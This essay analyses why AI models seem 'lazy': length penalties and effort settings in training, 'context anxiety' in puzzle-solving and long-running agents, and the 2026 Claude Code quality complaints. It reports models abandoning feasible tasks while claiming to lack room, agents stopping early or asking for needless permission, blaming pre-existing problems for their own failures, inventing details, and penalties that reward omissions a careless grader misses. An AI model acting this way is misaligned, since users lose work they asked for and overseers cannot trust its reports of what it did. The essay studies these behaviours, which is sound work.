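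Training can teach a model to follow the requested length by rewarding it. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on stories of up to 4,000 words and deducted points for missing the target length. The model's quality and its accuracy in meeting the target largely held up on requests for up to 12,000 words. So the longest text in a model's fine-tuning data isn't necessarily the longest it can write.

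In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. A grader's preference about length can thus become a habit of the model. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, a Fortune article (Nolan, 2026), Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, recalls that human graders tended to prefer longer answers, which looked more thorough, so models learned to write long ones. He says developers then began rewarding concise answers because long ones cost more, and that if they push too hard in that direction, models start to do less than the user asked.

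Ma and Liu cite research on the first half of this account. It found that reward models, which are programs that learn to predict people's grades, gave higher scores to more detailed answers. The second half is harder to check from outside the companies, because it depends on how each one balanced the two pressures. If Singhal is right, wordiness and unfinished work can come from the same attempt to get the length right. That would fit the complaints from the winter of 2023, when some users reported missing code and others found the same model too wordy.

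Graders can also favour short texts without anyone intending it. The grader in the *POLARIS* experiment deducted points for clichés, inconsistencies and other faults. A shorter story has less room for such faults, so it could get an inflated score. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the target length, with a minimum of 0.15. A story a quarter of the requested length would keep half its reward.

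The order in which training attempts finish can also affect how long a model's responses become. DeepSeek (2026), the Chinese company, describes a system that starts many attempts at once and trains its DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model on them as they finish. Short attempts finish first, so they dominate the early batches. DeepSeek discards some of them because the model might otherwise get too used to short responses and learn to stop early.

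### How training puts a price on length

A length penalty shortens responses deliberately. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in March, gives the formula for Composer 2, the coding agent in Cursor's editor:

```
C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))
```

Here *x* is a weighted mix of everything the agent used, including reasoning, tool calls, the number of turns and the final message, and *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 2, the formula simplifies to *x*/(1 + *x*). These values are only for illustration, as is treating one unit of *x* as a step. The first step then adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.167 (2/3 − 1/2) and the eleventh adds 0.0076 (11/12 − 10/11), so the second step adds about 22 times as much as the eleventh.

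Cursor chose this shape because users notice each additional bit of effort more on an easy task than on one that takes hundreds of tool calls. It reports that the agent learned efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once. It also penalised the agent for writing to-do items and leaving them unfinished.

This formula gives a model little reason to give up when a job gets long, though someone who thinks of the model as lazy would expect it to. An agent that stops after 80 steps of a 100-step job reduces its penalty by only 0.0024. If completing the job earns 1 point, continuing is worthwhile even if the chance of success is only 1 in 400. The incentive to stop is much greater at the beginning, where skipping the second of two steps reduces the penalty by 0.167. A penalty like this would therefore be more likely to lead to skipped checks on small jobs than to big projects abandoned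 near the end.

DeepSeek uses a penalty that depends on an effort setting *b* between 1 and 100:

```
penalty = min(C_max, k(b) · ℓ / L_norm)
k(b) = k₀ · e^(−(b − b_min)/τ)
```

Here *ℓ* is the number of reasoning tokens, *L_norm* is a reference length, and *C_max* is the largest deduction allowed. The deduction per token, *k*(*b*), falls as the effort setting rises. If *τ* were 25, the deduction per token at effort 75 would be 37% of the deduction at effort 50, and at effort 100 it would be 14%.

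During training, a line in the system prompt states the effort level as a number, and the model makes several attempts at the same problem at each level. The training software compares an attempt only with others at the same level, so a long attempt at high effort isn't judged against a short one at low effort. This teaches the model to reason at greater length when the number is higher. Customers can choose "low", "high" or "max", which stand for 50, 75 and 100.

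On eight sets of questions, raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 made the average response two to three times as long. On the hardest mathematics set, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. A poor answer at low effort may therefore be the result of a default that somebody other than the user chose.

### Effort settings and the amount of work

The settings that companies call "effort" don't work quite like a person's effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these settings in eight recent models. When a task could be solved at every level, a sensible worker would do what was necessary and stop, but the higher settings still cost far more, up to 42 times as much as the lowest. The researchers conclude that the setting acts more like a fixed multiplier on the amount of computation than like a budget that the model can leave unspent.

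Turning reasoning off didn't always reduce the work either. On tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna could solve at every reasoning level, it averaged 5.4 calls per task at low effort and 21.5 with no reasoning. The tasks also cost more than four times as much without reasoning.

Higher effort also led to more of what most people would call cutting corners. In one programming test, the project's history contained the correct solution, and GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the second-highest setting. Someone who equates low effort with laziness would expect the opposite. Sun and colleagues ran each programming task only once per setting, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

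### A price in training and an aversion in the model

Length penalties are still the best argument for taking the word "lazy" literally. Despite Cantrill's claim that a model gives up nothing by working, a model trained with such a penalty should tend to do the least work that still earns the reward. This is close to how Inzlicht describes people and other animals, who prefer less effort for the same reward.

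DeepSeek's explanation of its formula would also suit a worker deciding when to go home. The model has done the preferred amount of reasoning when the gain in its chance of solving the problem from one more token exactly equals the penalty for using it. If the benefit of extra reasoning shrinks exponentially, that amount rises linearly with the effort setting. DeepSeek presents this as a simplified justification for the formula, not as a description of what happens inside the model. But someone taking Dennett's intentional stance could use it to predict the model's behaviour, perhaps rather well.

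Whether a length penalty encourages unfinished work, though, depends partly on which tokens it counts. DeepSeek's penalty counts only reasoning tokens, so leaving out 28 of 40 dictionary entries doesn't reduce it. Cursor's also counts the final message, so the omission does reduce it, but this raises the average reward only if the grader often overlooks the gap. If a complete list earns 1 point, a list found incomplete earns nothing, and writing the missing entries adds 0.05 to the penalty, the grader would have to notice the gap less than 5% of the time. A small penalty is therefore enough to train a model to leave things out when the grader is careless, but mostly trains it to be efficient when the grader is careful.

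Penalizing length in training is also different from giving the model an aversion to writing long texts. The training software calculates the penalty after an attempt has ended and uses it to adjust the weights. The model doesn't receive the penalty as input, and the penalty no longer applies once the model is in use. Training may leave only a set of habits, such as ending a certain kind of list after about a dozen entries. Similarly, wings take a lot of energy to grow, and many birds on islands without predators have evolved to be flightless without any bird having to dislike flying.

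Training could also produce something closer to an aversion to work. A model might learn to estimate how much work remains and stop when the estimate is too high, since that would earn rewards on unfamiliar tasks too. DeepSeek reports that its model responds sensibly to effort levels between those used in training, so it has apparently learned something more general than a separate habit for each level. But the effort level is an instruction in the prompt about how thorough to be, and following an instruction to be brief isn't the same as wanting to avoid work.

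Researchers could test whether a model has an aversion to work by giving it two ways to solve the same problem and changing which one takes longer. A model that avoids work should switch to the shorter method, even in situations unlike its training, while one with a fixed habit should keep using the method it has learned. They could also search the model's internal activity for an estimate of the remaining work. If artificially raising that estimate made the model stop early on essays, lists and programs, that would be good evidence that the model represents effort as something to avoid, though it would not show whether the model feels anything about it.

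## Puzzles and projects abandoned with budget to spare

We would expect a worker who avoids effort to give up sooner when a job looks longer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple described something similar in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they tested such models on four puzzles whose size they could increase gradually.

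One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player must move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 4,095 for twelve.

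As the puzzles grew, the models at first used more tokens for reasoning. Near the size at which they stopped solving a puzzle, they began to use fewer, although most were well below their token limits. The drop was most pronounced in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues took the drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how current models reason. They also put the method for solving the puzzle in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but accuracy collapsed at about the same size. If the models had been failing because they avoided the work of finding a method, this should have helped.

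Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that many of these failures were abbreviated answers. When another user repeated the test, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen estimates that each move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks. Most of the models failed before nine disks. The full list of moves for eight disks would have taken about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen suggests that models may be poor judges of how much they can write.

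Length explains only part of the collapse. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Lawsen points out that the versions with six or more pairs have no solution, so a model loses nothing by giving up on them. But Claude also failed the version with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. A list of moves that a model cuts short for length should also be correct as far as it goes, but on the Tower of Hanoi, Claude made its first error within 50 moves when there were 12 disks, and only after more than 100 when there were 10.

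Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. The models could evidently produce the method. But Shojaee and colleagues had already supplied it in the prompt, and that hadn't prevented the collapse.

### Giving up and failing

Measuring how often models give up requires separating those runs from the ones where the model tried and failed. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues at MIT tried to do this in *Lost in Context* (2026). They gave each of six models 30 Tower of Hanoi puzzles at each of nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks, and asked for some reasoning followed by the full list of moves, one per line. Connection errors spoiled 35 runs, leaving 1,585.

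A language model acting as judge then searched each run's reasoning for remarks that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out. Remarks that the puzzle was difficult didn't count. The researchers classed a failure as giving up if the model abandoned the task while claiming that it lacked room, and as inability if the model attempted the task and got it wrong. They call giving up in this way "context anxiety", an informal name for a model's apparent worry about running out of tokens when it has enough.

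The table shows how many failures they attributed to giving up and roughly how many tokens listing the moves for 12 disks would take, based on their figures of 25 tokens per move for Claude models and 13 for the others.

| Model | Failures classed as giving up | Tokens needed for 12 disks | Output cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 102,400 | 64,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 53,200 | 60,000 |
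| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 53,200 | 60,000 |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 53,200 | 128,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 102,400 | 64,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 53,200 | 65,536 |

The number of spare tokens doesn't explain the differences. The two Claude models had the same cap and needed the same number of tokens, and Gemini had only slightly more to spare than DeepSeek-R1. The tendency to give up must depend largely on the model, and so probably on its training.

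Igbinedion and colleagues state that every puzzle fitted within the models' limits, but by their own figures the 12-disk puzzles exceeded Claude's limit, so giving up on them was the right response. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed about 86 puzzles, 30 of them with 12 disks, and it gave up in 73% of its failures. If it gave up on all 30, excluding them lowers that share to about 59%, which is still a majority. However, one of the published figures must be wrong, because the paper also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 2% of the 12-disk puzzles, which should have been impossible.

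The classification is rough too. Three people labelled 50 of the runs by hand. The automatic judges flagged 21% of the runs that the people considered free of such remarks and missed 20% of the runs that contained them. Gemini's 5.1% is low enough that it could consist entirely of false positives. Because the judges were instructed to look only for remarks, a model that commented on the length, made a real attempt and then made an error may have been counted as giving up.

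The researchers estimated the cost of these remarks with a regression, which adjusts for the model and the number of disks:

```
accuracy = α + β · remark + model effect + disk effect + error
```

Here *remark* measures whether the model complained about length, and *β* was −0.153, meaning that complaining was associated with accuracy about 15 percentage points lower. Among correct answers, those with a complaint were 54% longer, by about 2,300 tokens. "Lazy" is an odd word for a model that complains about the length of a job and then writes more than it needs to. But on a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid with blocked cells, correct answers with complaints were shorter, so the extra length may be specific to the Tower of Hanoi.

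### Estimates made after the answer

Igbinedion and colleagues think models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a solution will take. They asked each model for an estimate and divided it by the true number. The estimates were about 24% too high in runs with complaints about length and 19% too low in the others.

The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers asked for the estimate after the model had answered, by pasting the finished solution into a new prompt and asking how many tokens it contained. This measures how well the model counts the tokens in a text it is given, and doesn't prove that it expected a longer answer before it gave up. The model's guesses may simply lean towards a familiar middle value. It would then overestimate short texts, which abandoned solutions usually are, and underestimate long ones.

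An error of 24% is also too small to account for much giving up. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 3,300 tokens to list the moves for eight disks. If it overestimated that by 24%, it would expect to need 4,100 and still have nearly 56,000 to spare. The error would matter only at 12 disks, where it would raise the estimate from 53,200 tokens to 66,000, which is past the cap. A model that gives up on eight disks for lack of room must be wrong about something else, most likely the cap, which the prompt didn't mention. Or it may not be making an estimate at all. o3-mini may have declined to write 8,192 words because it had learned to respond that way to very long requests, and a list of 255 moves could trigger the same response.

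To test whether models give up because of a mistaken estimate or out of habit, researchers could first ask the model for its estimate in a separate session, so that the question doesn't affect the attempt. Then, in half of the attempts, they could tell the model how many tokens the solution takes and how many it may use. The correct figures should stop most of the giving up if a mistaken estimate is the cause, and make less difference if habit is.

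### Training a model not to give up

Igbinedion and colleagues tested one remedy. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on reasoning that had led to a correct solution and contained no complaints about length. They report that this reduced context anxiety by over 50%. In a stricter test, they trained the model only on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. The rate of complaints fell by 60% with three disks (from 5% to 2%), 57% with five (from 28% to 12%) and 46% with seven (from 63% to 34%).

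The training only supplied examples of reasoning that proceeded with the task. It did not reward effort or give the model information about its limits. Such a small intervention changed the behaviour, which suggests that the behaviour was more a habit of the model's reasoning than a fixed limit on its ability.

The model's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3% on puzzles with five disks and from 3.3% to 6.7% on puzzles with seven. There were 30 puzzles of each size, so it solved only two more with five disks and one more with seven, even though the complaints nearly halved at seven disks. Most of the complaints must have appeared in attempts that would have failed anyway, so stopping this model from giving up would mainly have given users longer wrong answers.

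When the researchers trained the same model on all correct solutions, including those with complaints, its accuracy with five disks dropped to 46.7%. On the smallest grids, which appeared in neither set of examples, accuracy rose from 3.3% to 30% with the filtered examples and to 23.3% with the unfiltered ones, so much of that gain came from training on correct solutions, filtered or not.

### Projects that end too soon

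A coding agent can work for hours, and everything it reads and writes accumulates in its context window. An Anthropic engineer who used such agents to build whole applications found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work as it approached what it took to be the window's limit. The engineer also calls this "context anxiety". The behaviour largely disappeared with the next model tried, Claude Opus 4.5.

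Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that Sonnet 4.5 received its total token budget at the start of a conversation, typically 200,000 tokens, and an update after every tool use on how many tokens it had used and how many remained. Anthropic trained it to use these figures to keep working until the very end. The company compares a model without them to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock.

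But even an exact count of the remaining tokens can mislead a model if it can keep working after they run out. Many agents run in a harness, the software that feeds them context and decides when they continue. When the context window is nearly full, many harnesses summarise the earlier conversation so that the agent can carry on, a process called compaction. In its prompting advice from October 2025, Anthropic recommends telling Claude that this will happen, because otherwise it may try to finish as the limit approaches.

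One would expect this remedy to work for a misjudged budget, but the company's sample prompt also tells the model to be as persistent as possible and never to stop a task early. If the prompt works, those instructions may contribute as much as the information does.

The tendency doesn't seem to be a general trait of a model either. In the puzzle experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had the second-lowest share of failures classed as giving up, yet it cut Anthropic's long projects short. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* goes further than the engineer and describes the behaviour as "gone" in Opus 4.5, but doesn't explain what changed in training. The behaviour is still a concern for developers. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers the company's current models, lists "finishing long tasks" as a topic in its guide to Claude Fable 5.2 and "early stopping in long agent prompts" as a topic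 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Compacting with most of the window free

Some newer agents can decide when to compact their context. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, published by the chip company NVIDIA in November 2026, Devoto, Vem and colleagues tested four models on research questions about US government finances. The harness showed each model how full its context was and let it replace any stretch of the record with a summary.

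When the instructions told the models to consider compacting only at 85% of the limit, most waited until about that point. Without that instruction, Kimi K3 typically made its first summary at 29% of a 128,000-token limit, and Claude Opus 5.5 at 16%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro started at 40%. The instruction had less effect on GPT-6.1 Sol.

Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety too, but it differs from what happened with Sonnet 4.5. The models could see a gauge, so they were hardly mistaken about how much space was left, and writing a summary is extra work that lets the task continue. Summarising may even be good policy, since models tend to do worse with a cluttered context. But at limits of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about eight points lower without the timing instruction than when the harness handled compaction, a difference of around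 seven of the 90 questions. GPT and Opus had no measurable loss. The researchers suspect the cause is training that penalises long runs, as Kimi's did.

In another part of the study, Opus 5.5's behavior was closer to the original complaint. The models' context was limited to 64,000 tokens, and the harness warned them when it was nearly full. The other three mostly compacted their context and carried on, while Opus usually gave its answer and ended the task. Opus could also make more room, but it did so in only 4% of tasks across the whole experiment.

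### Research agents with money left over

Running out of context can't explain every project that ends early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents, both running Claude Opus 4.8, the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own tokens, and further credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions and rejected both.

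One agent had used just over a third of its token budget and the other about 40%. The first had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both could check their token use and the time at any moment and, according to the logs, often did. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automatic reviewer had rejected the paper again.

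In a human researcher, this would look like laziness or indifference, but the same agents did plenty of tedious work. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their rented computers and revised their papers through repeated rounds of criticism. They did not abandon a weak approach and start again, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed the result. They suggest that models learn from human writing how long things take, and so underestimate how much an agent can do in seven hours.

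A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the opposite problem. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with it, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the money on early hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the harness for this run restarted the agent whenever it stopped with budget remaining, so GPT-5.6 couldn't have left two-thirds of its money unspent. Such a loop is a more dependable way to keep an agent working than reproaching it, though in this case it didn't produce a better paper.

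### "Anxious" as a rival to "lazy"

Like "laziness", "context anxiety" is a term from folk psychology. It attributes to the model a belief that it is running out of context and a feeling about that. It is more useful than "laziness" for predicting what an agent will do because it includes the belief.

Suppose an agent has converted 30 of 50 files to a new format and says it will leave the rest for another session. A user who thinks it is lazy will expect it to stop on any tedious job, however much room it has, and will scold it or offer a reward. Another user may think it has misjudged its budget. She will expect it to stop near a supposed limit, so she will tell it how much room is left or that the harness will make more. Sonnet 4.5 behaved as the second user would expect. Her diagnosis leads directly to something she can change, as did that of the programmer who noticed that Gemini "thought"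 her project used the wrong software tool.

Describing this as a feeling adds little. Someone who takes the word "anxiety" seriously might reassure the agent by telling it "you have plenty of room". That may well work, but it gives the agent information as well as comfort. Comparing the effects of "there's no need to worry" and "you have 150,000 tokens left" would help show whether the comfort matters. Until someone makes that comparison, "misjudged budget" describes the same cases without suggesting that the model is upset.

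Most agents are not pessimistic about their budgets either. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded five models working on four kinds of task, from pushing boxes in a puzzle to managing a warehouse. They then replayed each run up to a given step and asked the model to estimate, as a range, how much more it would need to finish, or to say that finishing was impossible. This avoids the weakness of the Tower of Hanoi estimates because the model answers before the work is done. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it.

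The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues calculate that stopping each run when the model declared its task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For many tasks, then, users lose more when agents carry on too long than when they give up.

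These results don't rule out context anxiety in particular models, and the estimate a model gives when asked may not guide its behaviour when it isn't asked. But they make it unsafe to assume that an agent that stopped early overestimated the work. It may have underestimated the work and believed it had finished, or it may have reported finishing work it never did.

### Why a fresh start looks like rest

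Before Opus 4.5, Anthropic's engineer dealt with the problem with context resets. The harness stopped the agent, cleared its context window completely and started a new agent with a file describing the state of the project and the next steps. Compaction alone had not been enough for Sonnet 4.5 because, according to the engineer, an agent working from a summary of its own history doesn't get a clean slate.

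From the outside, resetting an agent looks much like giving it a night's sleep. Its work gets worse towards the end of a long session, and after the reset it works well again. A manager who thought the agent was tired would therefore choose roughly the right remedy.

But the treatment works for a different reason. Rest restores something that work has used up, while a reset clears the record the model was computing from, so it takes effect at once. Leaving the agent idle overnight would not help. A rested translator also remembers yesterday's pages, but the new agent, like a colleague starting the next shift, has only the handoff file and whatever it can find in the project.

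The comparison with rest also wrongly predicts what happens if the old record is reloaded. Reading about yesterday's work would not make a rested translator tired again. In Anthropic's newer system, the harness keeps a complete log of the session outside the context window and can reload any part of it. If a harness reloaded everything, including the count of tokens used, the new agent should be as inclined to wrap up as the old one was, without having done any work.

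A reset clears the long record, which makes models less coherent whatever they are told about their limits, and also moves the agent further from its stated limit. Resets therefore can't show which of the two causes agents to wrap up early. A harness could separate them by showing a false count of remaining tokens. If an agent with a nearly empty window wraps up when the count shows 5,000 tokens, the count is enough to cause the behaviour. If an agent with a nearly full window carries on when the count shows plenty of room, a long record isn't enough by itself.

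Developers have a practical reason to want the answer, since a reset takes extra tokens and time, and anything missing from the handoff file is lost to the next agent. In the research experiment, a software fault forced 14 resets in one project and five in the other, and the agent lost accumulated context each time. Correcting a misleading count would take one line in the prompt.

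## Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become careless, asked for needless permission and stopped before jobs were done. Anthropic published a detailed account of the causes within weeks, so readers can compare its diagnosis with the users'. OpenAI never fully explained the similar complaints of late 2023.

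The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip company AMD. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that she filed it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 2 April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the complaint's username to her through a LinkedIn post. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that other users were cancelling their subscriptions.

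Users disagreed about the cause. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), much of the speculation was that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to cut costs or to free computing power for Mythos, a newer model. Anthropic denied this. Others blamed the model's personality. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user told Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, about giving similar problems to Claude Opus 4.6 and to a small open model. The user thought Opus understood the problems perfectly well but avoided them, and attributed this to "avoidant tendencies" and to training that pushed the model to get each task over with.

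### One user's logs

Laurenzo's complaint included an audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which an agent reads, searches or changes a file or runs a command. The logs belonged to the programmer Ben Vanik. He posted the full audit, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), on his GitHub account and writes that Claude produced it from "my extensive data". VibeCodeHQ credits Laurenzo with the analysis, but Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), an engineer's history of the episode, attributes the complaint to her and the analysis to Vanik. The figures therefore describe one very heavy user, who was running many agents at once on four projects.

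| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A programmer who changes code without reading it first, or who keeps proposing the "simplest" fix, is cutting corners. Claude used the word "simplest" 2.7 times per 1,000 tool calls in the earliest period and 4.7 times in the last one shown. But some of the changes don't look like avoiding work. Claude increasingly rewrote whole files instead of making small edits, which requires writing more text. In the worst sessions, it reversed its own reasoning more than 20 times in a single response.

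The 33.7% figure is also less damning than it looks. The audit counts an edit as unread if the agent hadn't read the file in its "recent tool history", without defining how recent. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for 1 April records a change that lets the editing tool work on files the agent has viewed with other commands, "without requiring a separate `Read` call first", so the tool had evidently required one until then. In many of these cases the agent had probably read the file earlier in the session and was relying on that old reading, though this is risky when several agents are working on the same project.

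Vanik's own use of "lazy" changed less than one might expect, and he was already calling Claude lazy fairly often in the audit's baseline period. According to the audit, the word's frequency in his prompts rose from 0.07 per 1,000 words before 8 March to 0.13 afterwards. Given how much he wrote, that is about 22 uses in the five weeks before and 27 in the three and a half weeks after.

### The script that caught "good stopping point"

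Claude Code lets users run a script whenever the agent tries to end its turn. Vanik wrote one that searches the agent's last message for 49 phrases, such as "good stopping point", "should I continue" and "known limitation". If the script finds one, it keeps the turn from ending and sends the agent a correction. In the correction for "good stopping point", Vanik asks whether the task is done, tells the agent to continue if it isn't, and adds that sessions are unlimited. If the agent tries to stop again in the same turn, the script lets it, to avoid trapping it in a loop.

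The audit calls this script a "laziness guard" and reports that it fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, with a peak of 43 on 18 March. The largest category, with 73 cases, was "ownership dodging", in which Claude attributed a failure to something other than its own changes. Permission-seeking accounted for 40, stopping too early for 18, calling something a known limitation for 14, and remarks about session length for 4. If misjudged context limits had been the main cause, as they were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, there would probably have been more than four remarks about length.

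These categories add up to 149, not 173. The daily counts add up to 176, although they cover only some of the projects and so should total at most 173. Defenders of the audit argued on GitHub and Hacker News that Claude's authorship didn't matter because the counts were mechanical. That is a fair reply to anyone who suspects Claude of inventing the whole pattern, but the sums still need checking.

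A phrase is also only a rough sign of a fault. The script counts every mention of a "pre-existing" problem as an excuse, on the grounds that Vanik's projects passed all their tests before the agent touched them. In the Hacker News thread, another programmer objected that Claude had found problems in his projects and correctly labelled them as pre-existing. Agent Hypervisor reports "zero false positives" for the script, but the audit doesn't describe any check for them.

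The most striking claim is that the script never fired before 8 March, but the audit suggests that it wasn't running then. According to the audit, Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, and the script was "unnecessary during the good period". Nothing in the audit indicates that he searched the older logs for the same phrases, although its percentages imply about 125,000 tool calls before 8 March and 110,000 after it.

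The audit reports that Vanik had to correct Claude for dodging ownership 6 times before 8 March and 13 times after. This makes the zero even harder to accept, because the behaviour occurred at least occasionally in the earlier period. The later rise in caught messages is also uncertain, because a growing list of phrases will catch more of them even if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Running the finished list over all the surviving logs would settle both questions.

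The audit's cost figures contain a larger error. It reports that Vanik's requests to Anthropic's servers rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, and the estimated cost from $345 to $42,121, though he typed about the same number of prompts in both months. But he typed 5,608 prompts in February, and every prompt needs at least one request, so the February figure must leave out most of his usage. The 80-fold increase that Agent Hypervisor repeats therefore isn't real. The audit itself attributes part of the increase to his decision to run more agents.

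### Cherny's replies

Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning from users in early March and had hidden all of it by the 12th. The audit's main thesis links this to the decline. It argues that Anthropic was already letting Claude think less, and that hiding the reasoning kept users from noticing.

Cherny replied that the change affected only the display. Skipping the summaries users had previously seen made responses faster, he said, but did not reduce the reasoning or its budget. He added that Claude had analysed logs that left out the reasoning, and so might not have detected that any took place.

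For the audit, Claude used the signature on each block of reasoning, a string of characters that is longer when the reasoning is longer, to estimate the length of reasoning it couldn't see. These estimates support Cherny. The median block was about 560 characters in the first five days of March and about 600 after 12 March, when all the reasoning was hidden. The large drop had come in February, when the median fell from about 2,200 characters in the period up to 8 February to about 720 later that month.

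The audit also infers from differences by time of day that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Before 8 March, the median signature was 2.6 times as long in the best hour of the day as in the worst, and afterwards the ratio was 8.8. But the best hour in the later period, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks of reasoning. Excluding that hour and another with only 50 blocks brings the ratio back to 2.6.

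Cherny did name two changes that could have reduced reasoning. On 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason at each turn instead of working with a fixed budget. On 3 March, by his account, Anthropic had lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. He explained that users had complained that Claude used too many tokens per task (Fortune, 2026). He told users who wanted more reasoning to raise the setting, and closed Laurenzo's complaint.

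About five hours later, Cherny had read five conversations from another user and reached a different conclusion. He acknowledged that these sessions had already been running at high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made up details, such as a version number and a list of software packages, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off until Anthropic had investigated. One user reported that this made a huge difference, but the user whose conversations he had read tried it and soon posted more failures.

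### Three faults in the product

On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. It found no fault in the API that developers use to call Anthropic's models directly.

The earliest change was the lower default effort setting, which the company dates to 4 March. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. The company announced the change in a message inside the program and later made the setting more visible, but most users stayed with the default. One of them told Cherny that he had noticed only when output quality "nosedived", and that he lost perhaps a day of work. He switched to maximum effort and hadn't had a terrible session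 since.

Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April and called the earlier reduction "the wrong tradeoff". The changelog for that day mentions only business customers and developers who pay by use, so individual subscribers like Vanik may have waited longer.

On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a bug in how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. That reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can take into account on later turns why it made each edit. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic's servers had to process the whole conversation again, and the company meant to save time by clearing the old reasoning once. Instead, the program cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the agent was working on a task, even the reasoning behind that task disappeared.

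Users saw an agent that forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools because it was working from a record with the reasons missing. A manager might well describe a colleague who behaved this way as careless. The bug saved nobody any effort, since it increased the amount of processing and made users reach their limits sooner. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments hid the problem from its staff, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

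The remaining change was to the system prompt. Anthropic was about to release Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, so on 16 April it added an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limit most final responses to 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. The company later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider range of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

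Anthropic doesn't explain why a limit on words should make code worse. The text between tool calls may help the model reason, much as GPT-4V answered questions about a picture more accurately after describing it. The effect was small. If the drop was three percentage points, a user who gave Claude ten tasks a day would have seen about one extra failure over the whole period the instruction was in force. Few people could have distinguished that from bad luck based on their own experience, let alone identified the cause.

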